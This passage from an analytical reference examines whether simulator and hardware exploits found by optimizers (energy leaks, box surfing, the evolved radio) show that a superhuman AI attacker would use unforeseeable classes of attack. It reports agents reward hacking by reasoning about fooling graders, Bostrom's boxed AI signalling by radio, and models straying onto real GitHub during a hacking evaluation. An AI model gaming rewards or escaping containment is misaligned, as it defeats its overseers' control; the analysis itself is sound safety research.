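Yet Bird and Layzell's description of their system did not include radio signals or other computers. An oscillator has no input, so they had no reason to look for one. A radio engineer would surely have said that the board could pick up a nearby computer, but only if someone had thought to ask. Bird and Layzell concluded that unconstrained evolution in hardware will "potentially exploit any physical characteristic that can influence circuit behavior". Those characteristics include heat, light, vibration and the mains supply, and no experimenter can be sure of having listed them all.

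This makes the two circuits the strongest candidates for novel channels among the recorded cases, and it explains why writers on superintelligence like to cite the radio. In a simulator, every effect of an agent's actions passes through a finite program. Anyone who read the code closely enough could have found even the overwritten timer in Q\*bert. A physical circuit has no such complete description, because the designers' diagram leaves out most of what the circuit does.

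Neither Thompson's chip nor Bird and Layzell's board is a simulator exploit. Both circuits obeyed the laws of physics, so the search had no wrong calculation to exploit. A simulated version of the oscillator experiment would not have produced a radio unless the simulation had included the computers across the room.

The metal box blocks radio signals wherever they come from, so Bird and Layzell would not have needed to identify the computers as a source in advance. They would still have needed to think of radio, and the box would not have stopped a circuit from depending on the room's temperature.

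## How the recorded cases sort, and what other testers find

The verdicts below are this reference's own, because neither Lehman and colleagues nor Dharna and colleagues sort their cases by whether the flaw was of a known kind. The last three columns cover the earlier questions about class, remedy and channel. "Probably" means that nobody has confirmed the cause, or that practitioners evidently knew of the problem but there is little dated evidence of this.

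| Case | Failure class | Class described earlier? | Remedy available? | Route within the description? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's twitching swimmers | Integration error | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sims's jumpers | Contact error, or a coding slip | Probably | Unclear | Yes |
| Cheney's vibrating robots | Late contact correction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Carbon atoms on one point | Energy formula used outside its range | Probably | Yes | Yes |
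| Feldt's aircraft brakes | Unhandled NaN, or overflow | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distant tic-tac-toe move | Unlimited memory use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hiders who ran away with a wall | Missing boundary | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Ramp pushed through a wall | Contact error | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Box surfing | Push without an opposite force | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Q\*bert: jump with Coily | Game logic, cause unknown | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
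| Q\*bert: endless bonus | Out-of-bounds write, in theory | Probably | Probably | No |
| NERO wall-walking | Engine bug, cause unknown | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |
| NetHack hallucination | Goal check that reads the display | Probably | Yes | No |
| StarCraft hand-off | Unsafe default between two programs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Doom fireballs | Learned model wrong outside its data | Yes | Partly | Depends |
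| *Thompson's chip (hardware)* | Stray physical coupling | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Evolved radio (hardware)* | Radio interference | Yes | Yes | No |

The table omits badly chosen scores, creatures that exploded without gaining from it, and searches that fooled a mathematical checker. It also omits Sims's creatures that swam by hitting themselves and the second physical law that the carbon search broke, because nobody has described either exploit in enough detail to sort it.

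Eight of the 15 simulator cases belong to a class of flaw that someone had already described, and the other seven probably do too. None clearly belongs to a new class. Remedies available at the time would have stopped ten of the exploits and probably an eleventh. They would have reduced the Doom exploit without removing it, and their effect on the other three can't be determined. Eight exploits stayed within the system as its designers described it, five used a novel channel, and the remaining two are unsettled. Both hardware cases used a novel channel, although their class of flaw was known and a remedy was available.

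Some of the seven "probably" verdicts on the failure class are more doubtful than others. For the carbon atoms, the runaway hiders, box surfing and NetHack, the mechanism is clear, and the only weakness is sparse documentation. Nobody has confirmed the cause of the jumpers, the NERO wall-walking or the endless Q\*bert bonus. If all three were new kinds of flaw, the count would be twelve known and three new.

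The count of novel channels is less stable. It rises from five to eight if riding a box and the Doom and NERO cases all count as routes the designers had not described. It falls to three if ChildOfCv's theory about Q\*bert is wrong and NetHack's screen check, which the designers wrote themselves, counts as part of their description. The soft robots, the tic-tac-toe player and the StarCraft units count as novel either way.

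The unknown-unknowns argument depends on exploits that belong to a new class, have no remedy and use a novel channel. No case currently meets all three conditions. Only the NERO and endless-bonus cases still could, depending on their true causes, but somebody already knew about the NERO bug. The sample is smaller than it looks, because the 15 rows come from 11 projects, and three of the rows come from hide-and-seek.

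### How the record is biased

Both collections favour surprising cases, and Lehman and colleagues call theirs a "greatest hits" collection. This bias should make the exploits look more novel than they usually are. If neither collection contains a clearly new class of flaw, an ordinary sample would probably contain none either. The bias may be weak, though, because the people who were surprised were seldom specialists in numerical methods.

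Dull failures go unreported, which has the same effect. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) gives an idea of how many there may be. Its researchers tested over ten robot-control models in simulation and found that a robot would often put an object in the right place, but the simulator would then throw it out. In one case, a can was clear of a basket's wall at one physics step and overlapped it at the next. The overlap arises too quickly for the camera to catch, so the footage shows the can flying out but not why, and the benchmark counts the episode against the robot.

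These ejections are a known effect of the solvers that compute contact. They come from the same late detection of contact that Cheney's robots used, but they aren't exploits, because they hurt the robot's performance. The researchers built a tool that records every physics step and flags any object that starts to move faster than gravity or the robot's touch can explain. It then replays the episode and reruns it with one simulation setting changed. Few of the older experiments had such a tool, so ordinary contact errors could easily have gone unnoticed.

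Missing diagnoses bias the record the other way, toward known failures. Researchers may patch a symptom to get on with an experiment and never learn the cause, and unexplained glitches are less likely to be published. When one is published, readers tend to give it the nearest familiar label, and "contact error" for Sims's jumpers may be an example.

Hindsight also makes the flaws look more familiar, since anyone who fills in the table has already read the explanations. A fairer test, which nobody seems to have done, would be to describe each simulator to specialists without revealing what the agents found, ask them to list the failures they expect, and compare their lists with the agents' findings.

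### A search for errors without agents

The agents can also be compared with testers that are not trying to maximize a score. *PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) used fuzzing, a standard software testing method in which one program feeds large numbers of generated inputs to another and watches for failures. It tested four physics engines: Brax from Google, Warp from NVIDIA, Taichi, and Nimble from Stanford.

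A fuzzer can easily recognise a crash, but a physics engine with a bug usually keeps running and returns wrong numbers. To spot wrong results without knowing the right ones, Xiao and colleagues relied on a property of simple mechanical systems. If two balls start with different positions or velocities and are subject to the same outside forces, they cannot have both the same position and the same velocity at a later moment.

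The test also uses gradients, which these engines compute to help train controllers. A gradient indicates how the final state would change if the starting state changed slightly. The procedure goes like this:

1. Take a starting state *s₀*, add a small change *Δs*, and simulate both versions under the same forces.
2. Use the engine's gradients to adjust *Δs* step by step so that the two final states move closer together. With *f* for the whole simulation, the quantity to reduce is *h(Δs) = ‖f(s₀ + Δs) − f(s₀)‖*.
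3. If the final states never come together, report an error in the gradients. If they do come together while the starting states still differ, report an error in the simulation itself.

The starting states had to be physically possible. When Xiao and colleagues chose poses for a robot arm at random, over 70 percent were impossible, for example with the palm inside a hard surface. Brax simulated these poses without warning, another case of an unchecked state. The researchers therefore started from a state they knew to be valid and collected more by running the simulation forwards.

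They tested each engine on a group of bouncing balls and on one other scene, such as a robot arm or a jumping elastic body, with 10,000 inputs per scene. Of the 80,000 inputs, 5,932 (about 7 percent) produced results that failed the test. The fuzzer prioritized starting states far from those that had caused no error. This typically found 30 to 40 percent more errors than random order, so feedback helps even a tester with no body and no goal.

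Some of these errors may be false alarms. Xiao and colleagues concede this for 341 inputs that showed none of the error patterns they had defined. They also set the thresholds for "close" and "different" by hand, and their method assumes that the system has no friction and is not chaotic. The second assumption is doubtful for the balls, which account for 3,447 of the errors. Each collision between balls magnifies small differences, so even correct gradients could fail to bring two runs together. The number of false alarms is therefore probably higher than 341.

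The number of separate bugs is also far smaller than the number of bad inputs. With the developers' help, Xiao and colleagues had traced seven bugs when they published, and the developers had fixed two. They describe one in each engine:

- Brax handled contact only at the end of each time step, although two bodies may touch at any moment within it.
- Nimble applied impulses twice when several objects collided at once, so velocities changed twice as much as they should.
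- Taichi's compiler, which translates the simulation code into a runnable program, mistranslated one instruction when it generated the code for gradients. The simulation itself was correct.
- Warp stored routines for the graphics processor and replayed them to save time, which sometimes broke the gradient calculation and left some values with a gradient of zero.

The Brax error is the same kind of contact failure that let Cheney's robots sink into the floor. A user had found it independently of the fuzzer, after an agent trained badly in the simulator. The developers also knew the weakness from their own experience and called it "definitely one of the big problems plaguing most simulators".

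Most of the agents in the table could not have found the faults in Taichi and Warp. Evolutionary algorithms don't use a simulator's gradients, and ordinary reinforcement learning estimates its own from rewards instead. An agent trained on wrong gradients would normally just learn badly.

PHYFU's method also has large gaps. It checks whether an engine is consistent with itself, so it can miss errors that the engine makes consistently, and an agent can gain free energy from such errors. Explicit Euler, the integrator that Sims's swimmers exploited, should pass PHYFU's test on a simple spring. Each step adds energy, but different starting states still lead to different final states, and the gradients of the faulty motion are correct. Box surfing would also pass, because the engine correctly computes the effect of a force that should not have been there.

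### Physics failures that people filmed

Players also find physics failures and post them online. For *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 500 video clips of such failures in games, 429 from YouTube, 54 from Reddit and 17 from GlitchBench, an existing collection. They sorted the clips into 17 categories with help from a language model and two physics experts.

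Violations of gravity made up 40 percent of the clips. Objects hung or drifted in mid-air in 22 percent of all clips, accelerated upwards in 16 percent and fell too late in 2 percent. Violations of Newton's laws made up 28.2 percent. The largest category in that group was motion that did not match the force applied (11 percent of all clips), followed by objects that spun for no reason (5 percent), sudden appearances or disappearances (4.8 percent), spontaneous motion (4.8 percent), unexplained changes of direction (1.4 percent) and instant jumps (1.2 percent). Impossible bodies or postures made up 13.8 percent of the clips, and objects that passed into each other made up 13.2 percent. Six small categories, including buoyancy and optics, made up the remaining 4.8 percent.

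These categories describe what a viewer sees, and the same fault can look different in different scenes. Suppose a simulator detects an overlap late and pushes two bodies apart too hard. If the push points upwards, the clip shows anti-gravity. If it is off-centre, the object spins. If a person has just kicked a truck, the truck flies away with far more force than the kick could supply. The categories for upward acceleration, spinning, spontaneous motion and mismatched force together make up 36.8 percent of the clips, and an unknown part of these may be contact errors. The 13.2 percent for visible overlap therefore does not estimate how often collision code fails. The shares also don't measure how often players meet each failure, because people upload the glitches that look funny.

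Individual clips can still be compared with the agents' exploits. In one, a person runs inside a stationary kayak and drives it forward because, as Li and colleagues note, the game treated an internal force as an external one. OpenAI's seekers used the same flaw to surf on boxes, but in the kayak game it was found without a trained agent. Players had also found the first Q\*bert exploit before an evolutionary algorithm did, and at least two remembered seeing the second.

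### Agents at work as software testers

After a search accidentally broke the simulator in his aircraft brake work, Robert Feldt saw that the same approach might be used to break software deliberately. Lehman and colleagues report that his papers later counted as important early work in search-based software engineering, which uses optimizers to test and improve programs. Game companies now use trained agents to break software in this way, and some of their studies compare what the agents found with what people found.

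The closest comparison comes from Electronic Arts. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained agents to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. They gave the agents the same controls as a human player and limited how fast they could react. In 20 separate runs, ordinary reinforcement learning found only two ways to score, a snapshot from the left in nine runs and a backhand from the right in eleven.

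To get more variety, the researchers trained agents one after another and did not reward each new agent for copying an earlier one. A goal counted as a copy if it used the same type of shot from within two metres of an earlier agent's usual position. When the researchers first showed the results to the development team, six of the strategies matched exploits that human playtesters had already found. These exploits were still in the game because the agents were playing an outdated version.

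This result is better evidence that the new method finds the same flaws as playtesters than that it finds them sooner. The playtesters had needed sessions of several hours, while two experiments with the new method took 14 and 48 hours of computing. The method saved human labour, but a person still had to decide which strategies were exploits and which were good hockey. The researchers were surprised that some agents scored without shooting at all. Their program failed to record this strategy because it stored a position only when the agent took a shot.

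Other studies report bugs that nobody had found before. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that Wuji, a testing system that combined evolutionary search with reinforcement learning, found three new bugs in a 2019 evaluation, and that the developers confirmed them. In *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to play two commercial online role-playing games. Their system found 15 bugs, four of them previously unknown, while the best other automated method found nine. They describe some of these as new types of bug, but they are comparing their system with earlier testing tools, not with everything that programmers know.

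The design of such tools makes new classes of flaw hard to find. Wuji detected bugs using four automatic checks that its developers had derived from 1,349 real bugs. If an agent had triggered a failure that none of the checks covered, Wuji would have reported nothing. A training run has no such filter because the agent only has to score well, which is one reason accidental exploits are still worth recording.

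Language models can also describe a problem in words, which loosens the filter. Maniar and Banatt (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, tested four models at Riot Games on an unpublished role-playing game in which the developers had planted 48 bugs. The models could not see the game's code, and a separate model checked their reports against it. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon did best, each finding 31 of the planted bugs and missing 17. Astra also found 11 unplanted defects that the developers had missed, and Argon found ten.

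A trained agent's main advantage as a tester is that training leads it to the errors that raise its reward. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) shows this with neural networks that had learned to imitate a walking robot from 10,000 rows of recorded motion. The networks were accurate on recordings they had not seen, but the recordings contained no falls. Controllers trained inside the single-network versions fell in at most 0.2 percent of 512 episodes there, but in all 80 episodes of a test with proper physics. Training had led them into situations 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those a working controller reached. The flaw was of the same class as in the Doom experiment, but testing accuracy on unseen recordings had not revealed this instance of it.

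These studies suggest that agents mostly find the same classes of flaw as other testers, and sometimes find instances that the others miss. None of the studies gives agents and people equal time on the same system, so it is still unclear whether agents find flaws sooner. Agents probably have the clearest advantage when an exploit requires a long series of odd moves that brings no reward until the end. A fuzzer that varies starting positions would be unlikely to find the NetHack hallucination trick, and earlier learning agents had missed it too. A stronger search can therefore find flaws that a weaker one misses, even when the underlying mistake is an old one.

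## From simulator glitches to superhuman hackers: the argument premise by premise

No simulator exploit in the table is clearly a new kind of flaw. How much this matters depends on how heavily the unknown-unknowns argument relies on evidence from simulators, and its best-known defenders rely on that evidence less than retellings of the argument suggest.

### Where the argument comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the most general version in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015). He calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the setting. A novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but does know that the program won't reach out and knock the board over. People can play tic-tac-toe perfectly,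 so even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies.

Yudkowsky calls a domain rich if it has too many irregular possibilities for people to find all the best strategies, and if its known rules don't let them easily prove that a given outcome is impossible. Tic-tac-toe as a pure game of logic is at the poor end of his scale, and the human brain, the internet and the real world are at the rich end. He thinks almost all real-world problems are rich, because most things in the world affect many others. For example, a player in a real chess game can bribe the opponent, drug them, or switch pieces while they look away. As a working rule, he would give nearly any superintelligence at least a one in three chance of being uncontainable, unless it can do little more than report whether mathematical statements are provable.

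An agent is *strongly* uncontainable if we would not expect its solutions to work even if it showed them to us in advance. Similarly, someone from the eleventh century who saw a drawing of an air conditioner would not expect it to cool a house, because they would not know how pressure affects temperature. *Advanced agent properties*, on Arbital, the reference site where Yudkowsky published these ideas, connects this to richness, because a rich domain is more likely to have rules that nobody knows yet.

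Simulator anecdotes play a very small part in the argument. Yudkowsky suggests in one sentence that most stories of algorithms doing surprising things can be seen as cases of algorithms searching where people find it hard to look. Such an algorithm can be hard to predict even if it is less capable than a person overall.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom relies on examples from physical hardware. He describes Thompson's tone-detecting chip and the evolved radio to show that even a blind search can find solutions that human designers would not consider. Elsewhere he imagines an AI locked in a computer with no robot arms or network connection. It might still send radio signals by running computations that move the electrons in its circuits in the right pattern. A metal enclosure would block the signals, but Bostrom points out that people might easily have overlooked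 the need for one, and he wonders how many equally subtle weaknesses remain. He advises readers to become less confident each time a design that seemed foolproof turns out to have a flaw.

In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), the security technologist Bruce Schneier uses examples from simulators. A simulated soccer player kicked the ball out of bounds so that the goalkeeper had to throw it back in, leaving the goal undefended. A block-stacking agent was scored on the height of one block's bottom face, so it turned the block upside down. A simulated creature grew so tall that it could cross the finish line by falling over. In each case the fault was in the goal or the rules of the task, and nothing in Schneier's account suggests that the simulated physics failed.

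Schneier concedes that critics can blame badly specified goals, and that all three cases come from simulated environments. He thinks the problem is more general, because any system that optimizes for a goal will tend to reach it in ways people did not expect. In a shorter version for Wired, *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (2021), he concludes that "there will always be unanticipated hacks".

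His later essays don't need simulator examples, because AI systems have since begun to break into real computers. Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, base their argument on such attacks and end by suggesting that the biggest surprises may come in ways nobody can yet imagine.

Popular writers make the leap more directly. How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!* goes from the evolved radio to machines too clever to contain. It describes the radio as "escaping the boundaries of the simulation", but Bird and Layzell evolved it on a physical circuit board, not in a simulation. A forum post, *Surprising examples of non-human optimization*, takes the same circuits from Bostrom and infers that there are solutions "which humans are just not capable of conceiving".

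None of these authors argues from numerical errors in simulators to attacks that nobody could name. But their claims fit together with the simulator stories into a single argument:

1. Optimizers have found exploits that the designers of their environments did not foresee.
2. They found them because a search does not share human preconceptions.
3. Real systems have more undescribed channels than simulators do.
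4. So a far stronger attacker would use classes of attack that defenders cannot list in advance.

### Human preconceptions and the number of attempts

Premise 1 is true if it refers to particular exploits. Sims predicted that evolving creatures would find energy leaks, but neither he nor Cheney's team predicted that robots would evolve fewer cells and so get a longer time step. But the premise is only about designers. Players had already found one of the Q\*bert exploits, and a specialist in numerical methods could have warned Sims about his first integrator.

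The explanation in premise 2 is harder to assess. A fitness function certainly doesn't specify what swimming should look like. Schneier adds that people can keep track of only about seven pieces of information at once, while an AI system has no comparable limit and considers more types of solution. One of his examples is AlphaGo's Move 37, which he says no human would have chosen. But that was a strong move within the rules of Go, so it shows an unusual strategy, not a new kind of flaw.

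A simpler explanation is the number of attempts. OpenAI's seekers needed about 380 million games to discover box surfing. A person playing one game a minute, nonstop, would need more than 700 years to match that. With so many tries, even a player with ordinary human habits might have climbed onto a box and noticed that it moved.

An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could start one group of agents from recordings of human play and another from random behaviour, then give both the same number of games. If preconceptions keep agents from finding exploits, the first group should find fewer. If the number of attempts matters most, both groups should find about the same number.

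Premise 2 also fits current AI systems less well than it fits evolutionary algorithms. Language models learn from human writing, so they absorb many human assumptions, along with published descriptions of known attacks. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that each exploit now tends to involve more steps, and more complex ones, and that agents explicitly reason about fooling the grader. It cites Thaman's finding that 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes include an explicit rationale. Sims's swimmers had no concept of a simulator. An agent that knows what a test is can look for weaknesses on purpose, which makes it more dangerous, but it may well begin with weaknesses people have written about.

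A stronger system could still go beyond what it has read, probably by reasoning better than people. The blindness of evolutionary search is weak evidence about whether a system could reason that well.

### Channels that the description leaves out

Premise 3 has better support. The evolved circuits showed that a physical device can interact with its surroundings in far more ways than an agent in a simulator can. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* contrasts most research on evolving sensors, in which the search has to satisfy many constraints, with evolution in nature. The small bones of the mammalian ear evolved from jaw bones, which had earlier been gill arches in fish, without anyone specifying in advance that a jaw could become part of an ear.

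Even a simulated game runs on a physical computer. Yudkowsky illustrates this with tic-tac-toe, which is easy to contain only if the player can't turn some transistors into a radio and bribe a bystander over the internet to punch the opponent. In a modest real example, the evolved tic-tac-toe player crashed its opponents by exhausting their memory.

Software adds its own channels for exploits. Schneier argues that complex systems with many rules are especially vulnerable because their rules can have unintended consequences in more ways. A recent test by the UK's AI Security Institute shows how easily a task description can leave something out. *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the prompts told AI models to imagine they were experts in a hacking contest and to break into three connected environments. At one point the models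 seemed to recognise that they were dealing with the real GitHub, a public website where programmers share code. Schneier said that the AI had gone beyond the assignment without breaking any explicit prohibition.

But a system can have many undescribed channels without having any of an unknown kind. Yudkowsky's list of ways to win a real chess game includes bribing the referee and sabotaging the cameras, which the rules of chess don't mention but any tournament organiser could name. Only his last entry, reaching the goal by some entirely different path, leaves room for a class that nobody can name, and he gives no example of it. Like the bribery and sabotage, the radio interference in Bird and Layzell's experiment was of a familiar kind, though unlisted.

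People sometimes cite two mathematical theorems to support the wider claim. Schneier cites Gödel's result that mathematical systems are either incomplete or inconsistent, and believes that something like it is true of systems in general. The theorem covers formal systems that can express a certain amount of arithmetic, and shows that if such a system is consistent, it contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Those statements don't give anyone a way into a computer. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, treats cognitive uncontainability as another name for the unpredictability of AI, and relates it to Rice's theorem. That theorem shows that no method can correctly decide, for *every* program, whether it will show a given behaviour. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program, especially if they wrote it to be easy to check. Neither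 theorem concerns how many kinds of attack exist, and both were already true when all attackers were human.

A rich domain is also harder to attack. Schneier explains that most examples of AI hacking came from simulated environments because an optimizer needs formal rules, a clear goal and feedback. Most human systems are ambiguous, which protects them for a while. He expected financial systems to be among the first exceptions, since their rules already suit computers. Computer networks are another exception, because an attacker usually learns at once whether a break-in has worked.

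### From unforeseen instances to unforeseen classes

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises are about particular exploits and channels, while the conclusion is about classes of flaw. If an agent exploits a known class of flaw in a place where nobody had looked, that shows that people miss instances of the class, but not whether they could have named the class itself.

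Clive Robinson, a regular commenter on Schneier's blog, makes a much stronger version of this objection. In a comment on *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), he writes that AI systems find variations on the simplest instances in well-defined classes of vulnerability, and that they provably cannot find unknown unknowns. He offers no proof, but the original objection doesn't need one. AI systems may be able to discover a new class of attack, but their exploits of old classes are not evidence that they will.

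The air conditioner example suggests a stricter test. In *Strong uncontainability*, an agent meets this test if people who know its exact strategy in advance still wouldn't expect the strategy to work unless they learned further background facts. Most of the simulator exploits easily fail it. If the students had been told that an opponent would open with a move 22,026 squares away, they could have worked out that their programs would run out of memory. A numerical analyst told that Sims's creatures would twitch small parts very fast in a simulator using explicit Euler integration would have expected numerical errors.

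The evolved radio comes closer to passing. Bostrom reports that when the researchers first examined the circuit, they concluded that it should not work, as an eleventh-century engineer might have concluded about the air conditioner. But they were missing a fact about the room, not about physics. Thompson's chip comes closer still, since nobody seems to have established exactly how it worked, even afterwards.

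One reply from defenders of the argument is that knowing about a class of flaw didn't prevent its exploitation. Hiller and Lipson wrote that they had allowed bodies to sink into the floor of their simulator, but Cheney's robots exploited that weakness anyway. If people who understand a failure are still affected by it, the distinction between instances and classes may not matter much in practice.

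This reply has some merit, but simulators are a poor place to test it. Their designers deliberately trade accuracy for speed, as Hiller and Lipson did with their soft floor. When an agent exploits a weakness that designers knowingly accepted, that doesn't show it could get past defenses built to stop it. People who run real computer systems also accept risks to save time and money, so the reply may still be right about those systems. Settling that would require evidence from computer security.

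Simulator designers also weren't trying to resist an attack. They wrote code for users who wanted realistic results and had no reason to enter absurd inputs. As far as the published accounts show, none of them listed every way an agent might cheat before the experiment and then found that the agent had used a method not on the list. Without such a list, an unforeseen exploit is weak evidence about what people *can* foresee.

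Another reply is that the optimizers were weak. An evolutionary search moves in small steps, so it tends to reach the nearest flaws first, and these are likely to be common ones that engineers already know. A much more capable attacker could search further and find different flaws. Bostrom would agree that the searches were weak, since he writes that the search processes of his time were harmless only because they could not discover plans of the necessary difficulty.

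But these weak optimizers could fail millions of times without consequence, always against the same target, and nobody tried to stop them. Most attackers don't have that advantage. Someone attacking a bank's live network may get only a few attempts before the bank notices. This doesn't fully answer the reply, because an attacker who can get a copy of the bank's software can practise on it in private as often as they like. Still, a simulator's optimizer combined weak reasoning with great persistence, so it isn't simply a weaker version of a superhuman hacker.

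The last reply is that *a simulator leaves few other channels to find*. Its program is finite, and the agent usually controls only a few motors or buttons, so new classes of flaw may be rare there even if the real world is full of them. This is a good reason not to treat the simulator record as proof that superhuman attackers will stick to known classes. But it also weakens the record as evidence for new classes, because if simulators are too simple to contain such flaws, the flaws that agents found in them can't be small-scale examples of the danger.

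### A worked example with invented figures

Bayes's rule gives a way to see how much these cases should change anyone's mind. Take two hypotheses about a far stronger attacker. On the *listable* hypothesis, defenders could name in advance nearly all the classes of attack it would use. On the *unlistable* hypothesis, they could not. The evidence is that a simulator exploit turns out to belong to a known class. The rule is

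*new odds = old odds × P(evidence if listable) / P(evidence if unlistable)*

The probabilities in this example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a documented exploit has a 0.9 probability of belonging to a known class if the listable hypothesis is true and 0.6 if the unlistable one is. The second figure is well above zero because a weak search would often find familiar flaws even if many unfamiliar ones existed. An exploit from a known class then favours the listable hypothesis by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5 to 1. Someone who began with 50 percent confidence in that hypothesis would move to 60 percent.

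An exploit of a new class would be stronger evidence. Its probability is 0.4 under the unlistable hypothesis and 0.1 under the alternative, so it would favour the unlistable hypothesis by 4 to 1. That would outweigh three independent known-class cases, which together favour the alternative by 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1.

The 15 simulator cases in the table have causes in common, so multiplying by 1.5 for each one would give far too much confidence in the listable hypothesis. If all 15 were of known classes and independent of each other, they would favour that hypothesis by 1.5¹⁵, or about 438 to 1, and someone who began at 50 percent would end up 99.8 percent sure. But three of the cases come from the same game of hide-and-seek. Most involve a fairly weak search and a simulator whose designers cared about speed, and nearly all reached the public through two collections with organisers in common.

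To see what a shared cause does, suppose that there may be a restriction on the whole record: these searches, in these simulators, can reach only known classes of flaw. Give the restriction a probability of 0.8 on the listable hypothesis and 0.5 on the unlistable one. If it holds, every case will be of a known class. If it doesn't, each case separately has a probability of 0.5 of being known on the listable hypothesis and 0.2 on the unlistable one. For a single case, the totals are the same as before:

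*listable: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9*

*unlistable: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6*

For 15 known-class cases in a row, they are

*listable: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5¹⁵ ≈ 0.80*

*unlistable: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2¹⁵ ≈ 0.50*

The 15 cases together now favour the listable hypothesis by only 1.6 to 1, compared with 1.5 to 1 for a single case. They show almost conclusively that the restriction holds, but once we know that, further cases of the same sort add no evidence about superhuman attackers. A case from a different setting, such as a strong attacker against a carefully defended system, would add more evidence than another dozen simulator glitches.

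The result also depends heavily on the figure of 0.6. People who stress that the optimizers were weak, or that simulators have few channels, are in effect arguing for a figure nearer 0.9. At 0.85, a known-class case favours the listable hypothesis by less than 1.06 to 1, and at 0.9 it is no evidence either way.

Hindsight weakens the evidence too. If people classifying flaws afterwards would give a familiar label to half of the truly new ones, the probability that a case *looks* known rises to 0.95 on the listable hypothesis and 0.8 on the unlistable one, and the ratio falls from 1.5 to about 1.2. Finding a dated description from before the exploit reduces this problem, which is why the "probably" verdicts in the table deserve less weight than the "yes" verdicts.

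### A weaker and a stronger conclusion

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two conclusions. The weaker one is that attackers will find flaws that defenders have overlooked, even in classes of flaw that defenders understand well. The stronger one, which the unknown-unknowns argument depends on, is that defenders can't even name the classes.

The simulator cases support the weaker conclusion well. Experienced people overlooked flaws in code they had written themselves, and fairly simple searches found them. In the cases involving novel channels, Cheney's team and the StarCraft researchers had overlooked how parts of their own systems interacted. So a defender may know every relevant class of flaw and still misunderstand how their own system fits together. Bostrom's worry about the isolated computer is largely of this kind, because his overlooked radio transmitter relies on physics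 that engineers already understood.

The simulator cases don't support the stronger conclusion. If anything, they count slightly against it, by about as much as in the example with a shared cause, and by less for anyone who thinks simulators could hardly have revealed a new class of flaw.

People who accept the stronger conclusion therefore need other reasons, and the best ones come from history. *Strong uncontainability* argues that people of the tenth century could not have contained people of the twentieth, although they were biologically the same, and asks why we should be the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. This argument doesn't depend on simulators. Its weakness is that people understand some subjects better than others. The same entry says we know enough chemistry to be sure that even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive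 reagents, which rules out a whole class of actions without listing each one.

A computer system is somewhere in between. People designed its logic and can read its code, but it runs on physical hardware and has human users, and *Advanced agent properties* counts human psychology among the rich domains. *Strong uncontainability* considers an AI inside a computational sandbox with no rich output channels. It leaves open whether the highest reasonable confidence that the AI is contained, under the best conditions, is closer to 20 percent or 80 percent.

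The two conclusions also call for different preparations. Someone who accepts only the weaker one can rely mainly on class-wide remedies, but accepting the stronger one means also needing measures that limit the damage from any kind of attack. In their essay on Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds and exploits software vulnerabilities, Schneier and Barath Raghavan recommend two such measures, which they call "bog-standard": putting restrictive layers around systems that nobody can patch, and giving each component only the access it needs. Neither requires a complete list of attacks, although the people who build the layers still have to know which channels run through them.

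## Whether knowing the class of a flaw protects a computer system

SQL injection persists even though a standard remedy works against the whole class of flaw. Many websites store data in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. If a site pastes a visitor's text straight into a command, the database may run part of that text as a command too. Jeff Forristal described the problem publicly in 1998. The standard remedy is to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as instructions. This works for any text and takes almost no extra effort. Yet SQL injection ranked second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), one place higher than the year before.

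### Remedies for a whole class

The largest trial of a class-wide remedy has been in memory safety. In languages such as C and C++, a faulty program can read or write outside the space reserved for a piece of data, or keep using memory after releasing it. Bounds checking prevents out-of-range errors by checking that 0 ≤ *i* < *n* before a program uses item *i* of a list of *n* items, numbered from 0. Memory-safe languages such as Java and Rust add these checks automatically wherever the compiler can't show that they are unnecessary, and also prevent the use of released memory.

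Google reported in 2024 that memory-safety flaws had fallen from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent. Its programmers had left most of the old code alone and written a growing share of the new code in memory-safe languages. That was enough to produce the drop because such flaws are concentrated in recent code, while older code has had years of repairs.

Formal verification is more ambitious. Its users write a mathematical description of what a program must do, then prove that the code meets it for every possible input. In 2009 a team in Sydney completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The code had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof had about 200,000 lines. The work took about 20 person-years.

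### Why known classes persist

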